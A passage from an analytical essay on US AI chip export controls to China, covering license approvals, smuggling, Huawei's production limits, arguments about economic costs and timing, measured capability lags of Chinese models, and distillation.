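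The next reversal involved a much better chip, the H200, which the administration began to approve for sale to China in December 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this official in January by replacing the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review. The rule capped exports of a chip to China at half the number sold for use in the US. Exporters also had to show that the sales would not take factory capacity away from American customers, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

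On November 19, 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee made the chip license records public. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and its American competitor AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese companies, and the government had approved more than 879,000. The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on intermediaries that may be fronts for smuggling.

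ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military. Bessent nevertheless said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

The approved chips have more total processing power than all the chips Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia described its shipments as "limited", without giving a number, and said in November that it had stopped them even though it still held approvals.

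It is hard to say how much of the shortfall Beijing caused, because the American conditions were also strict and Nvidia says that licensing took more than half a year. Beijing's role is clearer in the case of the H20, which it kept out of China. That contradicts Amodei's claim that US export controls are the "only thing" that can keep China from getting millions of chips.

Beijing's limits on American chips weaken the case for controls less than they might seem to. Beijing can lift them at any time, and would have strong reason to if it came to share Amodei's view of what the chips are worth. The limits applied to a weak chip that competes with Huawei's products, while Chinese dealers went on selling smuggled Blackwells without breaking any Chinese law. If Beijing wanted to do without American chips altogether, it would presumably have stopped those sales too.

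Amodei's essay treats smuggling and gaps in the rules as the main threats to the controls, but license applications cover 3.4 million chips, several times the number smugglers seem to have moved. Whether China gets millions of good chips has depended at least as much on what the US government approves as on what it fails to catch. So Amodei was right to target the H200 sales in his remarks at Davos.

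### How many chips China can use

Adding up the routes gives a rough total for the end of 2025:

| Route | H100-equivalents | Range or main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1 to 1.2 million | Arithmetic speed understates the H20 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Rented chips | 670,000 or more | No reliable figure above the lower bound |
| All routes | About 2.3 to 2.5 million, or more | Depends mostly on rented chips |

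ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached a similar answer in two ways. Zakaria added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and an estimate of cloud access, and got about 2.7 million. A colleague who hadn't seen that number estimated how much computing China's AI companies need for the work they do, and got 2.8 million. The colleague admitted to a lot of guesswork and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

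Epoch AI's customs data indicate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then, that is about 14 million for the US and 2 million for China. If rented chips are included, China had access to roughly a sixth as much computing power as the US.

Both totals have grown since. If the $11 billion in the trade statistics is mostly AI servers, smugglers added 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. With Huawei's output and the few licensed H200s, China can probably now use between 3 and 4 million, and more if it rents much more than the lower bound. But according to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world total would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and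 the US share would be nearly 40 million. In the third quarter, Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s, which is probably more than smugglers have brought into China in three years.

If Amodei's threshold is taken literally, China has already crossed it, because the country as a whole can use millions of H100-equivalents despite US export controls. Epoch AI judged that smuggling was unlikely to reach the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with American companies. That still looks right, because the gap has widened even as smuggling has grown. All the chips that Chinese companies own, smuggle and rent come to about half of the 7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expected OpenAI alone to have by the end of 2026.

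## China's own chips and the economic case against the controls

American chips would matter much less to China if it could make enough good ones itself. Amodei expected Huawei to need 10 to 15 years to catch up. Critics think the controls shorten that time, because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei.

### What limits Chinese production

An AI chip is a package containing one or more large logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. China has trouble making either.

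Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose shorter wavelength can print finer lines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times to make fine patterns, which is slower and more error-prone. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold advantage through 2030.

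Yield is the share of dies that work. If flaws land on the wafer at random, with an average of *D* per unit of area, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is

e^(−*DA*)

Large dies fail much more often than small ones. In Epoch AI's example, a factory that gets a 70% yield on 137-square-millimeter phone processors would get only 12% on 800-square-millimeter AI dies.

This probably explains why Huawei switched to smaller dies. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, depends much more on SMIC and has dies of about 400 square millimeters. At the flaw rate in Epoch AI's example, that reduction would raise the yield from 18% to 35%. But the 950 also has less total processing power than the 910C, which McGuire took as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling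 to make good AI chips in quantity in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, his December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

Memory is an even tighter limit for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of logic dies a year. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it wouldn't have enough memory.

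Huawei did better than that because it had stocked up. In the last months of 2024, before the US restricted high-bandwidth memory, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks, most of them for Huawei. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for up to 1.6 million chips. Huawei had also got around the controls on logic dies. TSMC made nearly three million for it in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei placed about $500 million of orders in 2024 through a shell company. The US rule of November 2026 makes this harder to repeat. According to Morrison Foerster, it narrows the ways foreign factories can show that an unapproved designer's chips fall outside the controls.

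Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how much still depends on foreign memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The foreign stockpile, stretched by memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | High-bandwidth memory from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC |
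| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. Only 240,000 of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling numbers are highly speculative, because it inferred them from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

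One smuggling route exploits a gap in the rules. The US bans exports of standalone high-bandwidth memory to China, but it judges a finished package by its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an investigation by The Information into a smuggler who designs processors too weak for data-center use. Packaging firms outside China attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to these processors, and couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where technicians melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many memory stacks crack or warp on the way. The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and could not say how much memory arrives this way.

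Prices suggest a severe memory shortage. A Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of recent high-bandwidth memory had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves. In September 2026 it was quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. At the higher price, the B300 offers more than six times as much, though a Chinese company can't legally buy one without a license.

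### How much computing power China can make

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic wrote that Huawei would produce just 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These numbers match McGuire's. He multiplied the processing power of each company's chips, taken mostly from their published roadmaps, by the number he assumed each would make. The 4% and 2% come from his deliberately aggressive case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. His median case assumes half as many. Anthropic did not mention this, although the median case would have helped its argument.

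The aggressive case has so far been closer to the truth. For 2025, McGuire's median was 400,000 Huawei chips and his high case 800,000, which he described as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000. Its full estimates appeared in September 2026, with a summary by Somala and Bye (2026), *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | Later share |
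|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case (Anthropic's figures) | 2 million | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | Just under 4% | No single estimate |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | 240,000 | About 0.5% | About 1% in 2028 |

The 1.5 million Huawei chips in Epoch AI's estimate are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million Nvidia chips are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's share is at most 6%, even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of 2026, up 86% from a year earlier. That is compatible with 1.5 million for the year if production speeds up in the second half.

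Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, also make AI chips. In a rough comparison for 2025, McGuire estimated that Cambricon might add 12% to Huawei's computing power. But the US also has suppliers besides Nvidia, and he estimated that Google's chips alone added 34% to Nvidia's total.

Forecasts that compare China's chip supply with its own demand sound much better for China. The brokerage Bernstein expects China's chip production to exceed its demand by 2028, Forkast reported. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of a $67 billion home market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. These forecasts don't contradict McGuire or Epoch AI, because the Chinese market is small. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones in late 2025, by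 McGuire's count. Huawei could supply most of China's chips and still make only a few percent of what Nvidia makes.

*Escape Velocity*, by the research firm Futurum, is a more direct challenge. It puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory only one product generation behind and argues that China could catch up in 2028. Epoch AI agrees that the memory gap will shrink quickly. It estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, though, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory is projected to grow from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Multiplying the two gives a total gap in computing power of nearly 200 times in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. More memory would help Huawei, but its weak processors would then hold it back.

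Huawei does somewhat better at running finished models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI expects the total memory bandwidth of Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei also connects more chips into one system to make up for their weakness. Its CloudMatrix joins 384 of them, but uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. China can afford the extra power better than most countries because it has plenty of cheap electricity.

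All these percentages compare Huawei with Nvidia, which is growing very fast, so Huawei could reach Amodei's millions of chips while falling further behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028 if it uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In an optimistic scenario where China's memory makers expand roughly eighteenfold from the end of 2026, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030. That would be several times the computing power any American developer had at the end of 2025, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

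So Amodei is probably right that Chinese chips will not rival American ones this decade. He has less reason to think export controls can keep China from getting millions of good chips for that long. But even in the optimistic scenario, China's own factories would not produce that many until about two years after the date he now gives for powerful AI.

### Running and training models on Huawei chips

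Chinese companies can do less with Huawei's chips than their number suggests, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Programmers have spent many years adapting AI models to CUDA, the software layer for Nvidia's chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, makes it harder to use the chips' full processing power. On paper, Huawei's 910C has about 80% of the processing power of Nvidia's H100, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well.

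Training a model is harder than running one because one faulty chip or slow link can hold up thousands of other chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It then went back to Nvidia.

When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, both Nvidia and Huawei supported it from the first day, according to Wccftech. Huawei's Ascend 950PR chip can also process the compact 4-bit numbers that V4 uses. This is good evidence that Chinese companies can run a strong model for users without American chips, but it isn't evidence that they could have trained the model without them. In May 2026, Anthropic cited US government and media reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model, presumably V4, on American chips banned from sale to China.

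GLM-5, from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), is a better example of training on Chinese chips. Brookings described it as relying entirely on domestic chips and similar in coding ability to recent American tools. Training a good model on Huawei chips is therefore possible, but it isn't yet what the leading Chinese companies prefer. In July 2026, Li reported in the trade publication DIGITIMES that Nvidia still dominated the most demanding training (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

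Huawei seems to accept this division of labor. It markets the 950PR mainly for running models, which it expects to become the largest source of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. If Chinese companies run their models on Huawei chips, they can save their scarce Nvidia chips for training, so even chips that are poor at training can help China develop better models.

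### A protected market for Huawei

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that the controls give Huawei a home market free of its strongest competitor. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI computing market, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia accounted for 34% of AI chip shipments in China and Huawei for 28%, according to IDC. Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, Forkast reported.

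Huang is right about the direction of the market, but the US is only partly responsible. Beijing has limited imports of the chips Washington was willing to sell, and is pushing Chinese suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand. Even if the US dropped every restriction, Huawei would probably keep much of its protection from foreign competition.

Protection also can't raise Huawei's output much while memory is in short supply. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). A company that sells everything it makes gains little from more customers except higher prices. Those do give it money to invest, and Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026.

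The protected market may do more for Huawei's software. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because the best AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed the faults. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips now do the same for Huawei, and Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's CANN software competitive. Huawei also used scarce space on its 950 chip for hardware that makes it easier to adapt programs written for Nvidia. Once Chinese developers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they will have less reason to return to Nvidia if the US lifts the controls. They still use Nvidia chips when they can get them, so this shift is at an early stage.

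### Lost revenue

Before the controls, Nvidia got 20% to 25% of its revenue from China, according to McGuire. Companies that sell fewer chips have less money for research, and Brookings warns that the controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's largest chip market.

The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD applied to sell to China would be worth about $85 billion at the price of a smuggled H100. Many of the chips may have been cheaper models, so the real figure could be much lower.

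But Nvidia can lose those sales without losing the revenue if it can sell the same production elsewhere. It has barely been able to meet American demand, and memory is so scarce that Nvidia is reducing the amount in its next flagship chip. An extra H200 for a Chinese customer uses memory that could have gone into a chip for an American customer. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan 2026 capital spending of more than 30 times the $21 billion that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese AI chip suppliers to earn in China.

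This answer depends on the boom continuing. If the big American buyers cut back, as investors feared they would in January 2025, Nvidia would have spare production and would lose significant revenue by not selling to China. Huawei, meanwhile, would have kept its Chinese customers.

### Faster substitution

Another objection is that the controls speed up the Chinese chip industry they are meant to hold back. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the US restricted AI chips. Despite that spending, China still can't make enough good AI chips.

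The reply is right that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway, but the controls still seem to have made a difference. Chinese companies kept buying mostly from Nvidia through years of subsidies, and turned to Huawei in large numbers only after the US restricted Nvidia's best products. Bernstein puts Chinese chipmakers' share of the market at 17% in 2023 and expects 55% in 2027, according to Forkast. Some of that increase would have happened without the controls, but probably not all of it.

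Controls on finished chips increase demand for chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, but the US also limits how many these companies can make by restricting the equipment and memory they need. So far, the restrictions on supply seem to have mattered more. Huawei has more orders than it can fill because it lacks memory and advanced lithography.

Anthropic quotes a Chinese cloud executive who called the effect of American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, banning the imports does not speed up that progress much either. But an executive who wants to buy the chips has a reason to play down the worry.

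The controls seem to be changing the direction of Chinese research. Since SMIC can't print smaller transistors, Huawei plans to stack two or more layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Huawei aims to reach the density of a far more advanced process by 2031. Epoch AI found that China can still import most of the tools for joining the layers. Besi, a leading maker of these tools, earned about 27% of its revenue in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter.

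Huawei is trying stacking first on phone chips, which are smaller and run cooler than AI chips. It reports that the 2026 version fits 54% more transistors into the same area and uses 41% less power. AI chips are much harder to stack. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone dies would work, compared with 1% or 2% of those made from two very large AI dies. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies. If stacking works, though, it will make the lithography controls less effective, and Chinese companies might not have pursued it so soon without those controls.

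### The dependence on timing

The main economic costs of the controls take years to build up, while the benefits Amodei hopes for come during the period when powerful AI first arrives. Whether the benefits outweigh the costs depends heavily on when it arrives.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman made much the same point in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They wanted the US to tighten controls throughout the chip supply chain if AI is accelerating toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks. A month later, Brookings applied their reasoning and reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that AI progress had slowed to modest improvements, that useful applications now mattered more than building larger models, and that the US therefore had little reason to give up the Chinese market.

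Brookings's case for looser controls follows logically from its premise, but AI advanced much faster during 2026 than Brookings expected, so the case is weaker now than it was in February.

Ding's version of the argument doesn't depend on a slowdown, because he expects AI to spread slowly through economies and armies even if it improves fast. He writes in ChinAI that the benefits of the controls become "more muted" on that timescale. He also thinks the controls may lead China to develop its own high-end chips sooner. Companies may rearrange their supply chains so that future American controls can't reach them, and the US would then have used up its leverage before it mattered most.

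A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. The numbers are purely illustrative. Let *p* be the probability that powerful AI arrives, and starts to affect national power, before China has enough good chips of its own. In that case the controls bring a net gain of *G*. Otherwise they bring a loss of *L*, from lost sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry. Their expected value is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

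which is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* set at 100, the results are:

| Probability *p* | Expected value if *L* is 25 | Expected value if *L* is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −12.5 | −80 |
| 20% | 0 | −60 |
| 50% | +37.5 | 0 |
| 80% | +75 | +60 |

Someone who thinks the gain would be four times the loss should support the controls if *p* is above 20%, or above 50% if they think the two are equal. Amodei believes *p* is high and the gain enormous, so the economic objections hardly affect his conclusion. Ding believes *p* is low, so he can reject the controls even if he accepts that they would be valuable in Amodei's world.

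The controls may also change *p*. Suppose China would have enough of its own chips by 2036 without the controls, but by 2032 with them. A skeptic who puts the chance of powerful AI at 30% by 2036 but only 15% by 2032 would then have to use the lower figure. With a loss of 25, the expected value falls from +12.5 to −6.25, and the skeptic should oppose the controls. For someone who puts the chances at 90% and 80%, the value only falls from +87.5 to +75. Faster substitution is therefore a serious objection only for people who expect powerful AI late.

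The equipment and memory controls have the opposite effect, because they delay the year China has enough chips. On long timelines, they are easier to defend than a ban on finished chips, although they too encourage China to build supply chains that the US cannot restrict. A person who shares Brookings' doubts about superintelligence could consistently support selling China more H200s while opposing the sale of machines to make its own chips.

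## How far fewer chips hold back Chinese models

At the end of 2025, China had access to roughly a sixth as much computing power as the US. This matters to Amodei's argument only if fewer chips lead to worse models. Researchers usually measure how far Chinese models trail American ones as a capability lag, the number of months Chinese models take to match a level of ability that American models have reached.

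### Measurements up to June 2026

In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek's V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Epoch AI combined many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from 4 to 14 months.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the US government. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost and security. That November, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the startup Moonshot AI, was the best Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. It tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind them (CAISI 2026).

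CAISI's method comes from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

It then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

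CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity, it matched a model from February.

That spring, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap had narrowed from 12–14 months to "roughly two to three months" while the US was tightening its controls. If he is right, the controls seem to be failing at their main purpose. But Graylin did not explain how he got that figure, which is far below what CAISI measured at about the same time.

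### Kimi K3 and the months after it

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought it could cut the gap between Chinese and American models to "weeks".

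The most careful public estimate comes from a pseudonymous blogger, scaling01 (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* compares K3 with earlier American models on two indexes. K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. It was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's index, based on the blogger's own estimate of its score.

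Other informed observers were closer to the longer estimate. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, down from six to nine. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and probably six. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. This figure compares types of models rather than countries, but Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models of the summer.

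The gap then seems to have widened. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reported that American models held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index on December 8. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The lead had grown from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month. The article also cites a four-point gap in January, but that figure isn't comparable because Artificial Analysis used an older set of tests then. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

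| Date | What the estimate covers | Lag in months | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek V3 | 7 to 10 | Amodei's judgment |
| 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models over the period | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI, many tests on one scale |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 8 | CAISI, public and private tests |
| Spring 2026 | Chinese models in general | 2 to 3 | Graylin, no method given |
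| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI, public and private tests |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01, estimated score on Epoch AI's index |
| November 2026 | Chinese models in general | Up to 9 | Ahmed |

In June, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai) predicted that China would match Anthropic's top model before the end of 2026 (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*). With three weeks left in the year, Zhipu's newest model was 23 points behind Fable 5.2.

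### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests makes the largest difference to the estimated gap. V4 roughly matched two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests. On one public mathematics test, V4 solved 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

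Developers can prepare their models for public tests, and the answers sometimes end up in the training data. Many public tests have also become too easy to separate the best models from good ones. This makes it hard to judge China's progress from the 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models that Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index. A gap of a few percent on an easy test can correspond to many months of progress on hard tasks.

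Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 tests, 24 of which covered images or agent work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps. The company included no tests of cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35. In early results on FrontierMath, it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model. K3 did better on the Artificial Analysis index, partly because agent work and short programming tasks made up 58% of the index's weight. The version of the index introduced in October 2026 relies more on private questions, which is one reason Chinese models now look worse on it.

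Comparing release dates also understates the American lead if American companies test finished models for longer than Chinese companies do. Anthropic's staff, for example, could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its limited release to selected partners. The blogger scaling01 guesses that the extra safety testing could add another month to the lead.

Most estimates also look backward, measuring how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. Mythos Preview's large lead over K3 doesn't affect that number. Amodei's argument depends more on how long the US will have an ability before China gets it. On the trends that scaling01 fitted, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. The fastest-improving Chinese companies would match it about nine months after its release.

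The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier moves, so a shorter lag does not always mean a smaller gap in ability. If American models gain 16 points a year on some scale, a Chinese model 8 points behind has a lag of six months. If progress speeds up to 24 points a year, the same 8-point gap is a lag of four months. Mowshowitz made this point about K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

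The best estimate is that Chinese models lagged by four to six months in the summer of 2026, less in building web pages and more in hard mathematics and hacking. The autumn figures suggest the lag has grown since, but CAISI hasn't published a comparable measurement of the newest Chinese models.

### The lag that a chip shortage should cause

A lag of a few months may seem too small for such a large gap in chips. A simple calculation suggests it isn't. Suppose an American company has *C* times as much compute as a Chinese one, both increase their compute by a factor *g* each year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability by a factor *r* each year. If both learn the methods at the same time, the Chinese company reaches each level of ability later by

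12 × ln *C* / ln(*gr*) months

Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each have the equivalent of 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips. That is five times as much as ByteDance's AI team and at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek. With *g* at 4, in line with OpenAI's recent growth, the expected lags are:

| Compute gap | Lag if *r* is 3 | Lag if *r* is 10 |
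|---|---|---|
| 5 times (ByteDance) | 8 months | 5 months |
| 6 times (China as a whole, end of 2025) | 9 months | 6 months |
| 36 times (DeepSeek) | 17 months | 12 months |

The calculation ignores differences in talent and assumes that every company splits its compute between research and serving users in the same way. It still shows why the lag is short. When the compute behind the best models, adjusted for better methods, grows at least twelvefold each year, a company with a sixth as much is less than a year behind.

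The lags measured in 2026 are at or a little below what the gap for China as a whole would predict. But DeepSeek's V4 was only about eight months behind, while the calculation predicts 12 to 17. The dates may explain part of that difference, since the 36-fold gap is a forecast for eight months after V4's release. The rest must come from good engineering, copying, or chips that the estimate missed.

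By the same calculation, chip controls alone are unlikely to produce the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants. Anthropic cites a study which found that with tighter restrictions the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That ratio gives a lag of 8 to 12 months. Even if methods improve at the slower rate, a 24-month lag would require a ratio of 144. The shortfall may be why Anthropic also wants the US to stop distillation.

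### Delayed effects and other sources of chips

Export controls could take years to show their full effect. Chinese companies kept the chips they had bought before each new rule, and American companies mostly did not use their larger supply for much bigger training runs until 2026, with models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The wider gap in late 2026 fits this explanation. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in November, so the timing of releases may have exaggerated the increase. Part of it could reverse when Chinese companies release their next large models.

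Chinese companies also got many American chips through smuggling, rentals and licensed sales. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The trouble these companies took to get the chips supports the premise that chips matter. But because they had American chips, the short lag is little evidence of what Chinese companies could do without them.

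### Distillation

In its original form, distillation requires full access to the stronger model. That model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text, and training adjusts the weaker model to produce similar probabilities. These contain more information than the correct word alone because they also show which other words are nearly right.

Customers of a company like Anthropic normally see only the finished text, so other developers copy its models by training on that text. A developer sends the stronger model many tasks, collects its answers, throws out the bad ones, and trains its own model to produce the rest. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's attempts and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

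Distillation of this kind takes little compute because the stronger model has already found the solutions, so a model that copies them can skip the many attempts that reinforcement learning may need to solve a hard problem once. It doesn't replace pretraining, which took up more than 95% of the chip-hours in V3's final training. But it can save much of the compute that companies otherwise use for experiments and for generating training data, and those use far more compute than the final run.

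CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, as a way for Chinese developers to make up for their shortage of computing power. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. In its November 20 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committee also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, so not all of the American help was stolen.

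A Chinese response, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), describes distillation as a "widely accepted industry technique" and criticizes American companies for treating it as theft and a threat to national security. Graylin finds it hard to believe that most of China's progress is stolen, because researchers there publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers.

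Neither reply helps much in estimating how far distillation shortens the lag. Even a common technique can help a company that is behind more than one that is ahead. Good researchers can also save time by copying, and Anthropic quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese companies use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. But Graylin's numbers make it unlikely that Chinese companies would be helpless without distillation.

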